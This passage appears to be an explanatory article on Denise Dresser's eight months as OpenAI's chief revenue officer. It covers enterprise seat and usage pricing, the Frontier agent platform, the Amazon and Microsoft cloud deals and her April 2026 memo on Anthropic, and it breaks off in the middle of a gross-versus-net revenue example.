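# Denise Dresser's exit as OpenAI chief revenue officer, August 2026

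## How OpenAI sold to businesses, and why it hired Denise Dresser in December 2025

On 13 August 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, would leave after a transition period. She had joined eight months earlier from Slack, the workplace messaging service, where she was chief executive. The same day, OpenAI named Dali Rajic, most recently president and chief operating officer of the security company Wiz, as her successor (OpenAI, 2026).

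A chief revenue officer (CRO) is the executive responsible for a company's sales, and often for customer support and renewals as well. The job is separate from that of the finance chief, who handles budgets and accounts. At a company that sells software to other companies, the CRO decides how many salespeople to hire, assigns them customers, sets their targets, and forecasts the coming quarter's sales for the rest of management. Business software contracts often run for a year or more, and a customer whose staff never adopted the product has little reason to renew. Software companies therefore keep a separate team, usually called "customer success", to help buyers use the product.

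Dresser was OpenAI's first chief revenue officer, according to *Slack CEO leaves Salesforce to become OpenAI's first revenue chief* (2025), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. OpenAI already had a large business operation when it hired her.

### Seats, usage and large contracts

OpenAI charged businesses in two basic ways. It sold seats, which are paid accounts for individual employees in a business version of ChatGPT. A company with 500 seats pays for 500 people each month, however much they use ChatGPT. OpenAI also sold access to its API, the interface through which a customer's own software uses a model. A retailer might use it to build a shopping assistant, or a bank to build a tool for searching its research. API customers usually pay for the amount of text the model processes, measured in tokens (pieces of text, typically a little shorter than a word).

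Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI began with consumer subscriptions, created workplace subscriptions as teams took up ChatGPT, and then added usage-based pricing to those subscriptions "so costs scale with real work getting done". The API business grew at the same time. OpenAI had therefore already begun to mix per-seat and usage-based pricing when Dresser arrived.

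The distinction still matters much for revenue, especially with agents, programs in which a model works through a task over many steps without a person guiding each one. A coding agent may call the model repeatedly as it reads files, edits them, runs tests and checks the result. Spending can therefore rise without more users, as the research firm Sacra notes in its company profile *Anthropic*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and OpenAI's main rival for business customers, charged $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for one of its cheaper models in late 2026. At those prices, a job in which an agent reads three million tokens and writes 200,000 costs $8. If a hundred engineers each hand over ten such jobs a day, their employer pays $8,000 a day. A hundred of Anthropic's standard team seats, at $25 each, bring in $2,500 a month. The job sizes are invented, but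 they show why an AI company would care so much about winning software engineers.

Large contracts could include either kind of charge or both, along with training and engineering help. eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Former Slack CEO* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the consulting firm Accenture agreed to give ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for big organisations, to tens of thousands of its employees. Accenture also planned to help its own clients adopt OpenAI's agents, which made it a sales channel as well as a customer. OpenAI also had deals with the retailer Target and with Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software. Constellation Research's *OpenAI’s 2026 focus on practical AI points to enterprise* linked to an earlier analysis that put the possible value of the Intuit deal at $100 million. Contracts of this size take months of negotiation with lawyers, security staff and senior managers,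 which requires experienced salespeople.

Most of OpenAI's business customers were far smaller than Accenture. On 5 November 2025 the company announced that it had passed one million of them. OpenAI's *1 million business customers* (2025) counted every organisation actively paying for business use, through either ChatGPT for Work (its name for the workplace versions) or the developer platform. OpenAI also reported more than 7 million seats, up 40% in two months, and a ninefold rise in Enterprise seats over a year. That is an average of about seven seats per customer, and since some employers held thousands, the typical customer must have been very small. Because a dental practice with three seats and Walmart each count as one customer, the total is good evidence of OpenAI's reach but not of its revenue.

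OpenAI attributed the speed of this growth to employees already knowing the product. More than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and OpenAI argued that this familiarity made trial projects shorter and company-wide rollouts easier. If that explanation is right, and it is plausible, much of the selling happened before a salesperson was involved. That works well for small accounts, but it may not be enough to persuade a bank to run an important process on a model, because the bank will want to know about reliability, data protection and customer support.

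### What annualized revenue measures

Private AI companies seldom published full accounts in this period. They preferred to report annualized revenue, or run rate, which is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year. According to Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, companies typically multiply the most recent month's revenue by twelve. A company that takes in $100 million in December has annualized revenue of $1.2 billion, even if its actual revenue for the year was only $500 million.

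The two measures can be far apart, as they were for Anthropic in 2025. The company put its run rate at about $9 billion at the end of that year, which implies revenue of roughly $750 million in the latest month if it used the usual method. Its revenue for the whole year was $4.585 billion, according to Sacra, which took the figure from documents Anthropic filed in 2026 for its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Both numbers can be right because Anthropic grew so quickly that its monthly revenue was far higher at the end of the year than at the start.

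For a company growing at that pace, a run rate is a fair guide to current size but a weaker guide to future revenue, because annualizing a single month treats all income as equally durable. Customers on yearly contracts will probably still be paying for their seats in three months, while those who pay by usage can move work to another model or do less of it.

### OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025

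OpenAI was well ahead of Anthropic in total revenue. It took in around $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025, about 16% more than in all of 2024, according to reporting by The Information cited in NDTV's syndicated story *OpenAI Appoints Slack CEO Denise Dresser As Chief Revenue Officer*. Anthropic's revenue for the same six months was $1.2 billion, according to the IPO filing described in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Anthropic's figure is more reliable because it comes from a filing with the securities regulator rather than a press report, but any error is unlikely to be large enough to close a gap of more than three to one.

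By the end of 2025 the gap had narrowed, and OpenAI's annualized revenue was a little over twice Anthropic's. Friar put OpenAI's figure at more than $20 billion, while Anthropic's was about $9 billion.

These totals include individual subscribers, whom Dresser's job, as OpenAI first described it, did not cover. Neither company published a figure for business revenue alone at the time, but both figures can be roughly estimated. In January 2026 Friar said that business customers made up about 40% of OpenAI's business, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI首席营收官突然离职 本周第二位核心高管出走* (2026). That would be about $8 billion of the $20 billion total. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reported in June 2026 that business products were understood to bring in around 80% of Anthropic's revenue. If the share was about the same at the end of 2025, Anthropic's annualized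 business revenue was then a little over $7 billion.

That is close to parity, but the estimate is crude. It applies a mid-2026 share to a 2025 total and uses a rounded figure for OpenAI. The two companies may also have counted sales through cloud partners differently, an issue Dresser raised in April 2026. The estimate could easily be off by a billion dollars or two in either direction. It still suggests that OpenAI's big lead in total revenue came mostly from consumers, and that the two companies were already nearly equal in the market Dresser was about to enter.

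OpenAI still had more business customers than Anthropic, at least among clients of Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software and can see which AI companies its clients pay. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic first passed OpenAI on Ramp's count of business customers in April 2026, so OpenAI must have led in December. Ramp's clients are only a sample of companies, mostly American ones. OpenAI could have had more customers but roughly the same revenue if Anthropic's customers spent more on average, and there is some evidence that many of them spent heavily. When Anthropic announced a funding round in February 2026, it reported more than 500 customers that each spent over $1 million on an annualized basis, up from about a dozen two years earlier.

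Much of Anthropic's strength lay in programming. In February 2025 it launched Claude Code, an agent that reads a software project, changes the code and runs the tests, and in May it opened the product to the general public. OpenAI released a first version of its competing agent, Codex, in April and a cloud version in May. Anthropic's head start was only weeks, but it used the time well. By February 2026 the run rate of Claude Code alone exceeded $2.5 billion and had more than doubled since the start of the year. It was therefore probably a little over $1 billion in December 2025, perhaps a seventh of the company's total. That excludes what other software companies paid through the API for coding products they built on Claude.

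Use of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, was growing too. In its November post, OpenAI said usage was ten times the August level and that Cisco, the network equipment maker, had halved the time it spent on code review. OpenAI gave no starting figure, so the increase doesn't show how Codex compared with Claude Code.

In an interview for a December 2025 cover story, which Fortune (2026) later quoted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "maybe even the most likely world" that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year. As the head of a rival company, he had reasons to say so, but the growth rates gave his prediction some support. OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2025 was a little over twice its average pace in the first half of the year, while Anthropic's was nearly four times its own first-half average.

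OpenAI was also unprofitable and had committed more than $1 trillion to the cloud providers and chipmakers that supply its computing power, the Associated Press reported in the article that Fortune carried. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the commitments at $1.4 trillion over eight years, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Poaches Slack CEO for Revenue Chief Role* (2025), which also gives a cash outflow of $2.5 billion for the first half of 2025. Spread evenly, the commitments would average $175 billion a year, almost nine times OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025.

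The payments would not be spread evenly, and Friar said OpenAI committed capital in stages as demand appeared and wrote flexibility into its contracts. Friar also argued that limited computing power held revenue back. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. That is about $10 billion per gigawatt in each year.

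Three data points are too few to show whether more capacity brought in customers or the reverse. More capacity lets a company serve more customers, but a company with more customers can also raise the money for more capacity. A head of sales would face much the same task either way, because OpenAI had ordered an enormous amount of computing power years ahead and needed customers who would pay to use it.

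Businesses were the obvious source of more revenue, because most people used the free version of ChatGPT and OpenAI had not yet tried selling advertisements in it. Competing for consumers was also getting harder. Google had released Gemini 3 in November, and in early December Altman emailed staff to declare a "code red", telling them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and delay other products.

### Dresser's career at Salesforce and Slack

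Before joining OpenAI, Dresser worked at Salesforce, which sells software that companies use to manage their sales and customer relationships. According to Salesforce, she spent 14 years there, which puts her start at around 2011. For more than ten of those years, she built and led sales teams around the world, including those serving some of the company's largest and most complex customers. Such customers negotiate at length before buying and expect a named person to look after them.

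Salesforce announced in 2020 that it would buy Slack for $27.7 billion, and completed the purchase in 2021. Dresser helped integrate Slack into Salesforce, and the work continued under her after Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, made her head of Slack in 2023. Slack had spread much as ChatGPT later would, with small teams starting to use it and their employers signing larger contracts afterwards. Salesforce sold mainly to executives, so running Slack there meant working with both approaches. By late 2025, OpenAI already had plenty of business that began with small teams, and it wanted to sell more to executives.

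She also had some experience of selling AI to office workers. While she ran Slack, it released a tool that summarises channels and threads, another that explains company jargon, and a version of Slackbot, its built-in helper, that works as an AI assistant, according to The Verge's *OpenAI hires Slack's CEO as its chief revenue officer*. These were additions to a product that customers already had, which is different from selling engineers access to a model by the token. Engineers can compare a model with a rival's in an afternoon, and nothing in the career OpenAI described shows her selling to them in this way before.

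### The appointment of 9 December 2025

WIRED first reported Dresser's move, and OpenAI confirmed the appointment on Tuesday 9 December. Benioff told Salesforce employees in a message that week, according to TechRadar's *Open AI poaches Slack CEO as its chief revenue officer*. Rob Seaman, Slack's chief product officer, temporarily took over Dresser's duties.

OpenAI (2025) announced that Dresser would be in charge of "global revenue strategy across enterprise and customer success", which meant winning business customers and keeping them. The description did not mention consumer subscriptions, which supplied much of the company's income. Some coverage made the job sound bigger. Carey (2025), in *OpenAI Snaps Up Slack CEO Denise Dresser as New CRO*, included commercialising OpenAI's whole range of products. That could cover almost anything, so OpenAI's own wording is the safer guide to what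 it had hired her to do.

Dresser reported to Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, according to eWeek, TechRadar and TechRepublic. Lightcap had been at the company for about seven years and was a longtime friend of Altman's. But OpenAI quoted praise for her from Fidji Simo, who ran its products and business as chief executive of applications.

Simo's statement is the clearest account of what the company wanted. Simo wrote that OpenAI was on its way to putting AI tools "into the hands of millions of workers, across every industry", and that Dresser "has led that kind of shift before". Her experience, Simo said, would help make AI useful, reliable and accessible for businesses everywhere. OpenAI also argued in the announcement that the market Dresser would work in was changing, with companies moving past trial projects and single-use tools and now wanting AI they could depend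 on throughout the organisation and in their most important processes.

To show that customers were already benefiting, OpenAI reported that 75% of workers said AI had improved the speed or quality of their work. Many said they saved 40 to 60 minutes a day, and heavy users more than ten hours a week. At about the same time, OpenAI published a study of business use based on a survey of 9,000 workers and its customers' usage data. People's estimates of their own time savings are weak evidence, and OpenAI, which sells the tool, is not a neutral judge of it. A Wharton business school study that OpenAI had cited in November found that 75% of enterprises reported a positive return on AI and fewer than 5% a negative one. That study came from outside the company, but it also relied on what businesses said about themselves. These figures were useful to a head of sales, but they did not prove that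 a customer who had bought a few hundred seats would go on to rebuild its operations around OpenAI's models, which was the harder sale Dresser had come to make.

In the announcement, Dresser spoke in general terms, saying she had spent her career helping to "scale category-defining platforms" and looked forward to doing so at OpenAI in its "next phase of enterprise transformation".

The Associated Press described the appointment as a sign to wary investors that OpenAI was serious about making a profit, at a time when doubts about its ability to pay suppliers such as Oracle were feeding talk of an AI bubble. Friar had said that OpenAI's recent change in corporate structure made an IPO possible, although TechRadar saw few signs of one yet. An experienced sales chief is a sensible hire for a company considering an IPO, because public investors expect management to forecast sales and meet the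 forecast. But OpenAI did not give this as a reason in December, and its need for business revenue is enough to explain the hire.

OpenAI did not announce a sales target when it appointed Dresser. The closest it came was a few weeks later, when Friar said business customers accounted for 40% of revenue and predicted that their share would approach 50% by the end of 2026. That share is an awkward measure of a sales chief's performance because it also depends on consumer revenue. If OpenAI's total revenue doubled over the year, business revenue would have to grow to 2.5 times its starting level to reach 50% of the total. If total revenue stayed flat, business revenue would have to rise by only a quarter.

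## The sales plan from January to March 2026

Friar made the forecast about the business share of revenue in a CNBC interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2026. CNBC also released the interview as a podcast, Squawk Pod's *Davos 2026* (2026). The presenter, Becky Quick, had brought up Amodei's view that businesses are a more reliable source of money than consumers. In her answer, quoted in Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), Friar said that OpenAI's split between consumers and businesses had been 70/30 "at the end of last year" and was now 60/40, and added, "I think we'll end the year closer to 50/50."

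### What a 50% share required

To reach an even split from 60/40, business revenue has to grow by 1.5 times the factor by which consumer revenue grows. Suppose OpenAI starts with $60 from consumers and $40 from businesses. If consumer revenue is multiplied by *c* and business revenue by *b*, the two are equal when 40*b* = 60*c*, so *b* = 1.5*c*. With OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $20 billion at the end of 2025, that gives:

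| Consumer growth in 2026 | Consumer revenue at year's end | Business revenue needed | Growth factor for business revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12 billion | $12 billion | 1.5 |
| 50% | $18 billion | $18 billion | 2.25 |
| 100% | $24 billion | $24 billion | 3 |

Friar's prediction was less ambitious than it looks. She probably meant that the split had been 70/30 a year earlier, at the previous Davos meeting, because a ten-point shift within a few weeks is hardly possible. If so, business revenue had already grown during 2025 by a factor about 1.56 times that of consumer revenue. She was predicting a slightly lower ratio this time, though from a much larger base. Business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue by August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*.

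In the middle case, OpenAI still needed another $10 billion a year from businesses. At $25 a month, the price of Anthropic's standard team seat, that would take about 33 million more seats, nearly five times the total OpenAI had reported in November. The number of seats was growing quickly, so this was possible, but the revenue could also come from usage by agents.

### Frontier, a platform for agents

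On 5 February OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform on which companies build, deploy and manage AI agents. Dresser helped present it to reporters on a briefing call, where she said most companies still lacked "a simple way to unleash the power of agents as teammates" without reworking everything else, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026).

Fidji Simo explained the idea from a buyer's perspective. As chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart, Simo had assessed hundreds of software suppliers, and staff then spent months connecting the chosen tools to the company's systems. Simo told reporters that each tool did one job and could not exchange information with the others, according to *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises* (Goldman, 2026).

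A company using Frontier first connects its own systems, including data warehouses (databases that pool records from across a business), customer relationship software, the ticketing tools staff use to log problems, and internal applications (OpenAI, 2026). Agents then share the same information about the business. Without those connections, an agent answering a complaint might see the customer's email but not the order or warranty.

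The company can then build its own agents, use OpenAI's or bring in another supplier's. The agents can work with files, run code and use other software, whether on the company's own machines, in its cloud or on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026) describes an agent that handles a customer's problem from start to finish. It looks up the customer's record, checks company policy and files the update, and it passes the case to a person only when necessary. Agents also store memories of past work to use in later tasks.

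Each agent has its own identity, much like an employee's login, with explicit permissions. For example, an administrator could let the complaints agent read orders and issue small refunds but keep it out of the payroll system. Evaluation tools show managers which work is going well. According to OpenAI's product page, Frontier also keeps detailed logs, so a manager or auditor can trace what an agent did.

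TechTarget's *OpenAI Frontier AI agent platform targets enterprises* reported that, at launch, OpenAI gave few details about security or how Frontier would connect to existing systems, beyond support for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to tools and data. A company spokesperson told TechTarget that Frontier was not yet a packaged product on general sale. Frontier combined ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's existing tools for building agents with the work of "forward-deployed engineers", OpenAI employees who work inside the customer's organisation.

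OpenAI did not publish a price for Frontier and told interested companies to contact their OpenAI team. Sam Altman had said two days earlier that businesses wanted "something like an AI cloud subscription", with a ChatGPT Enterprise licence, security and the ability to run many agents. Judging by what the package contained, a Frontier contract probably combined charges for seats, usage and engineering help, on terms negotiated with each customer. That would make Frontier revenue hard to separate from the rest of OpenAI's business sales.

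### The first customers

OpenAI named HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber among the first companies to adopt Frontier. It said dozens of existing customers, including Cisco, T-Mobile and the bank BBVA, had "already piloted Frontier's approach". Axios reported that dozens of companies had adopted the platform, a stronger claim than OpenAI's.

At the launch, OpenAI published results from its earlier work with large customers. One unnamed manufacturer had cut a production planning job from six weeks to a day, and an energy producer had raised output by up to 5%, worth more than $1 billion in revenue. In another case, agents reduced the time needed to find the cause of a failed hardware test from about four hours to a few minutes. TechTarget noted that the aim was for the six new customers to match these results. The results therefore show what agents could do in favourable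 cases, but not what Frontier added.

HP's adoption of Frontier shows how long a large sale could take. HP began testing the platform in February, and OpenAI (2026) announced in late June that HP would expand its use across the company. By then, one engineer had used OpenAI's models to work through 122 proposed code changes in 43 projects, and HP estimated that its security teams were saving roughly 82 hours a week. Most of the finished work that OpenAI described involved its models, ChatGPT and Codex, while the work it described for Frontier was mostly still planned. Frontier, which launched in February, could therefore help Dresser win customers in the spring, but it was unlikely to bring in much revenue of its own so soon.

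### Why a platform is harder to leave

A company that uses only a supplier's API to access a model can switch suppliers within weeks. Its engineers need to connect their software to another model, adjust the prompts and test the results.

A company that runs its agents on Frontier has more to move if it changes supplier. It has connected its databases, set permissions for each agent and built tests of the quality of their work. Its agents have accumulated memories, and its staff have changed how they work. Another supplier would have to reproduce most of this before the customer could safely leave. In Network World's *OpenAI’s $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test* (2026), Scott Bickley of the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group expected such a system to be "quite sticky and difficult to migrate off of".

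OpenAI responded that Frontier used open standards and accepted agents from other suppliers. That should make individual connections easier to move, but it does less for the permissions, tests and memories. Accepting other suppliers' agents could even strengthen OpenAI's position, since a customer could replace one of OpenAI's agents with a rival's and still keep Frontier. This made Frontier a useful product for Dresser, whose job included keeping customers as well as winning them.

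It also put OpenAI in competition with companies that large customers already knew well. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sold tools for building and running agents. Salesforce, Dresser's former employer, sold Agentforce, which places agents inside the software that already holds customer records. Goldman pointed out that a customer may question paying Salesforce for each user if an agent can do a salesperson's paperwork without anyone logging in to Salesforce. Simo said OpenAI wanted to work with established software companies and that Frontier could help them reach customers.

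Anthropic had again moved before OpenAI. In January it released Claude Cowork, which brought its agents to ordinary office software, and it added tools for legal and marketing work the week Frontier launched.

Mark Beccue, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, doubted that OpenAI could quickly match its bigger competitors. He told TechTarget that they had account managers, contracts and their customers' trust, and that "it takes years" to build those. Arun Chandrasekaran of Gartner, another research firm, saw some appeal in OpenAI's offer because customers would get new features early and work closely with the people who built the models. Both points seem right for different buyers, since early access matters most to a company keen to experiment, while a cautious bank will care more about the account manager.

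### Consulting partners

On 23 February OpenAI announced multi-year partnerships with four consulting firms: Boston Consulting Group (BCG), McKinsey, Accenture and Capgemini. Their long history with big companies could help make up for OpenAI's short one. BCG and McKinsey would advise executives on where to use agents and how to reorganise work around them. Accenture and Capgemini would do some of that too, and would also connect Frontier to customers' data and software. All four agreed to set up dedicated teams, which OpenAI would certify and support.

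The executives OpenAI wanted to reach already listened to these firms, which had far more people to send to customers than a young AI company could hire in a few months. But OpenAI would depend on outsiders for part of its customers' experience, and consulting firms can also recommend other suppliers. OpenAI did not announce a minimum amount of business that the four firms had to bring in.

### The Amazon agreement of 27 February

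Four days later OpenAI announced a much larger partnership, with Amazon. Amazon would invest up to $50 billion, with the first $15 billion due by 31 March. GeekWire found the conditions for the other $35 billion in Amazon's securities filings. Amazon could invest it at any time, and would have to if OpenAI filed for an IPO or reached a milestone that is redacted in the public filing. The commitment would expire at the end of 2028, or earlier if the companies ended their collaboration agreement.

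OpenAI also agreed to spend $100 billion over eight years with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on top of an existing $38 billion contract. The new commitment was twice the most Amazon had agreed to invest in OpenAI, and included about two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.

The products Amazon could sell mattered more to OpenAI's salespeople than the investment, and OpenAI (2026) named two. AWS would be the only outside cloud provider allowed to distribute Frontier, although OpenAI could still sell it directly. The two companies would also build a "stateful runtime environment" for Amazon Bedrock, which gives AWS customers access to models from several developers.

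A stateful system stores information between the steps of a job. With a stateless API, if an agent is on the twentieth step, the customer's software has to send the model any information it needs about the first nineteen. The stateful system planned for Bedrock would keep track of an agent's memories, its connections to tools and its users' permissions, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*.

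Many companies prefer to buy models through their existing cloud provider because it already holds their data, their security staff have approved it, and their lawyers have signed its contract. The model is added to a bill they already receive, while checking OpenAI as a new supplier can take months. In a survey by the investment firm a16z, 65% of enterprises preferred products from established suppliers when these were available, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing. The survey was about established suppliers in general, not Bedrock in particular, but the same reasons apply to Bedrock.

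### What Microsoft's contract still prevented

Microsoft's exclusive rights limited what OpenAI could offer on Bedrock. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025, OpenAI's API remained exclusive to Microsoft's cloud, Azure. API products that OpenAI developed with other companies also had to run on Azure, but non-API products could run on any cloud. The agreement also ended Microsoft's right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services.

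On the day of the Amazon announcement, the two companies issued a joint statement to say that none of this had changed. Microsoft (2026) set out the position in some detail:

- Azure was the exclusive cloud for stateless access to OpenAI's models. Any stateless request that came out of the Amazon partnership would run on Azure.
- Frontier would continue to run on Azure, even when AWS sold it.
- Microsoft would receive a share of the revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers.

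OpenAI's simplest product for developers let them send a question to one of its leading models and get an answer back. AWS customers still could not buy this as an AWS-hosted service. The new stateful product was supposed to get around the restriction, but the companies expected it to take a few months. Frontier was open to only a limited set of customers. Dresser's team could therefore make a good pitch to AWS customers about the Amazon deal in March, but had very little to sell them.

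Even the stateful product was open to dispute. The Financial Times reported on 18 March that Microsoft was considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon, according to Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026). Unnamed Microsoft executives reportedly thought the arrangement was unworkable and went against at least the spirit of Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI. Bickley told Network World that OpenAI was trying to use a "loophole" between stateless and stateful systems, and advised early customers to be cautious. Bickley added that if the new environment only organised the work and sent each request to a model on Azure, Microsoft would be paid for that use anyway.

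Microsoft did not sue, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent advisory firm. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models on 27 April. OpenAI could then offer all its products through any cloud, but the restrictions had applied throughout Dresser's first quarter. She had given staff her view of Microsoft and Amazon in a memo earlier in April.

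### Dresser's part in the plan

As far as the public record shows, little of this plan came from Dresser. OpenAI had agreed the Microsoft terms six weeks before it announced her appointment, and Friar made the forecast of a 50% share. The Accenture relationship also predated her, although the wider consulting programme started during her time there and was among her responsibilities.

Amazon and OpenAI had dealings before Dresser joined OpenAI. Amazon's filing refers to a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI from May 2023, when Dresser was still at Salesforce. Altman and Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, presented the Amazon agreement together on CNBC, and Jassy said they had been talking "for a while". Dresser may have advised on how AWS would sell Frontier, but neither company credited her with negotiating the deal.

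It is harder to tell how much of Frontier was Dresser's work. It launched just over eight weeks after OpenAI announced her appointment, and dozens of customers had already tried the approach behind it, so the work must have begun before she could have had much influence. Simo told reporters she had wanted something like it since her time at Instacart. Dresser could still have shaped the choice of first customers or the terms they received. She is known to have presented Frontier to the press and taken charge of selling it.

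By February, OpenAI had also been adding salespeople and forward-deployed engineers "for quite some time," its spokesperson told TechTarget. In an April note published by OpenAI, Dresser described an agent that the sales team used on companies that had contacted OpenAI. The agent researched each company, scored it against a set of criteria, emailed the promising ones and updated the customer records.

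## Dresser's April 2026 memo on Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon

On Sunday 12 April 2026, four months into the job, Dresser sent OpenAI's staff a four-page memo about winning business customers. The Verge published the text. Dresser wrote much more bluntly about Microsoft and Anthropic than OpenAI had in its public announcements.

Six days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its annualized revenue was $30 billion, more than triple the figure at the end of 2025. OpenAI's was reportedly about $24 billion, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Exec Reveals New Strategy in Leaked Memo*. On those numbers, Amodei's prediction that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI within a year had come true in about four months. In *Anthropic's Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*, Peers made that case but also complained that run rates were not quite what investors needed, and that both companies should go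 public and publish proper accounts.

Earlier in April, Dresser told CNBC that businesses supplied 40% of OpenAI's revenue and would match consumers by the end of the year, Quartz reported. Friar had already made that forecast, and had given the same 40% figure in January. If both figures were exact, business and consumer revenue had grown at the same rate in Dresser's first quarter, and the split had moved no closer to even. But both were round numbers, so the split could have shifted by a few points.

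### Frontier as the default, Amazon as a channel

Dresser set out her plan as a series of numbered priorities. One was to make Frontier the default platform for companies' agents.

Being a large company's default platform makes it much easier to sell that company more agents after the first. The legal department might want an agent to review contracts while the finance department wants one to match invoices with payments, and each could choose a different supplier. If the company has already chosen a platform, both projects will probably start there, because the security checks are done and the databases are connected.

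It also gives OpenAI some protection when a competitor releases a better model. According to Sacra, companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. A company that did this on Frontier would remain OpenAI's customer.

Frontier was far from being anyone's default in April, when only a limited set of customers could use it. Anthropic later offered a similar product, Claude Managed Agents, which was still a test version in late 2026. It runs customers' agents for $0.08 per hour of activity, plus the usual charge for tokens.

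Another priority was to turn Amazon into a sales channel. Dresser wrote that OpenAI was "firing on all cylinders to establish this as a scaled distribution channel", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). She called customer demand since the companies announced their partnership in late February "frankly staggering". She also argued that the partnership would let OpenAI build "systems that can operate reliably over time and across complex business processes". This presumably referred to the stateful product planned for Bedrock.

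Dresser was writing to her own staff and had every reason to sound enthusiastic, but demand was not yet revenue. OpenAI still had very little to sell through Amazon. A company that asked about OpenAI's models on Bedrock in March might sign a contract in the summer, or it might settle for Claude, which was already available there.

Amazon also had a financial interest in Anthropic, since it owns a stake in the company and resells its models. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), Amazon booked more income from that stake in one quarter of early 2026 than from its entire advertising business. OpenAI could expect Amazon to sell its products, but had little reason to expect it to favour them over Claude.

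### What Dresser wrote about Microsoft

Dresser called the Microsoft partnership "foundational to our success" but said it "has also limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", which for many of them was Bedrock.

Dresser was right about the limit. Anthropic sold Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, so Amazon's cloud customers could add it to their existing bills. OpenAI's standard API was still unavailable on Amazon's Bedrock.

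OpenAI had accepted this restriction, however, most recently in the October 2025 agreement. The bargain had also brought it a great deal of money and computing power from Microsoft over the years, long before Dresser arrived and had to deal with the drawbacks.

Microsoft declined to comment to Axios. Relations were already strained, as Microsoft had begun listing OpenAI as a competitor in 2024. The exclusivity ended on 27 April, 15 days after the memo.

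### The case against Anthropic

Dresser made several criticisms of Anthropic, and they differ a lot in how well they have held up.

Dresser called Anthropic's failure to buy enough computing power a "strategic misstep." OpenAI, by contrast, had ordered far more than its revenue could yet pay for. Her criticism implied that Anthropic would soon have to turn customers away or slow their service. But Anthropic's revenue more than doubled from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, so it evidently found enough capacity to keep growing.

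Anthropic's delay in buying computing later raised its costs. In the third quarter it took in $1.72 for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure, down from $2.08 in the second. Anthropic attributed the fall in its profit margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, according to Sacra. By November it had also signed purchase commitments and leases worth around $895 billion, which suggests that it had come round to something like OpenAI's view on buying computing. Dresser therefore seems to have been right that Anthropic had bought too little, though if she expected this to stop its growth, she was wrong.

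Dresser also argued that Anthropic depended too much on one product. Anthropic was strongest in programming, and Claude Code accounted for about 18% of its $14 billion revenue run rate in February. Programming's share would be higher, perhaps much higher, if it included what other makers of coding tools paid for Claude through the API.

Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none supplied more than a tenth. Adding products to reduce dependence on a few customers can also lose sales. Forbes reported in November that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, had moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic released its own legal product.

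OpenAI was open to the same charge. Consumers still supplied about 60% of its revenue in April, mostly by paying for ChatGPT.

In the memo's harshest passage, Dresser wrote that Anthropic's public message rested on "fear, restriction" and the belief that "a small group of elites should control AI". She predicted that OpenAI's "positive message", which was to build powerful systems with suitable safeguards and give more people access to them, would win in time. Amodei has often warned in public about the dangers of AI, so the reference to fear has some basis. The part about elites is an accusation about Anthropic's motives, which sales figures can't confirm or refute.

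The passage is questionable sales advice, because a bank or hospital choosing an AI supplier might be reassured by one that talks about risk. Anthropic thought caution could attract customers. When OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign promising that Claude would stay ad-free.

### Gross and net revenue

Dresser's most specific accusation was that Anthropic's run rate was "inflated" by about $8 billion and that its accounting made its "revenue look bigger than it is". Without the $8 billion, Anthropic's run rate would have been roughly $22 billion, a little below the $24 billion reported for OpenAI.

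The dispute is about how to count sales through cloud providers. Suppose a customer pays Amazon $100 to use a model on Bedrock, and Amazon keeps $25 and passes $75 to the developer. The developer could report gross revenue of $100 and list Amazon's $25 as an expense, or report net revenue of $75.

The choice does not affect how much the developer earns in the end. Suppose the computing needed to answer the customer's requests costs the developer another $40:

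| | Gross method | Net method |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $75 |
| Computing cost | $40 | $40 |
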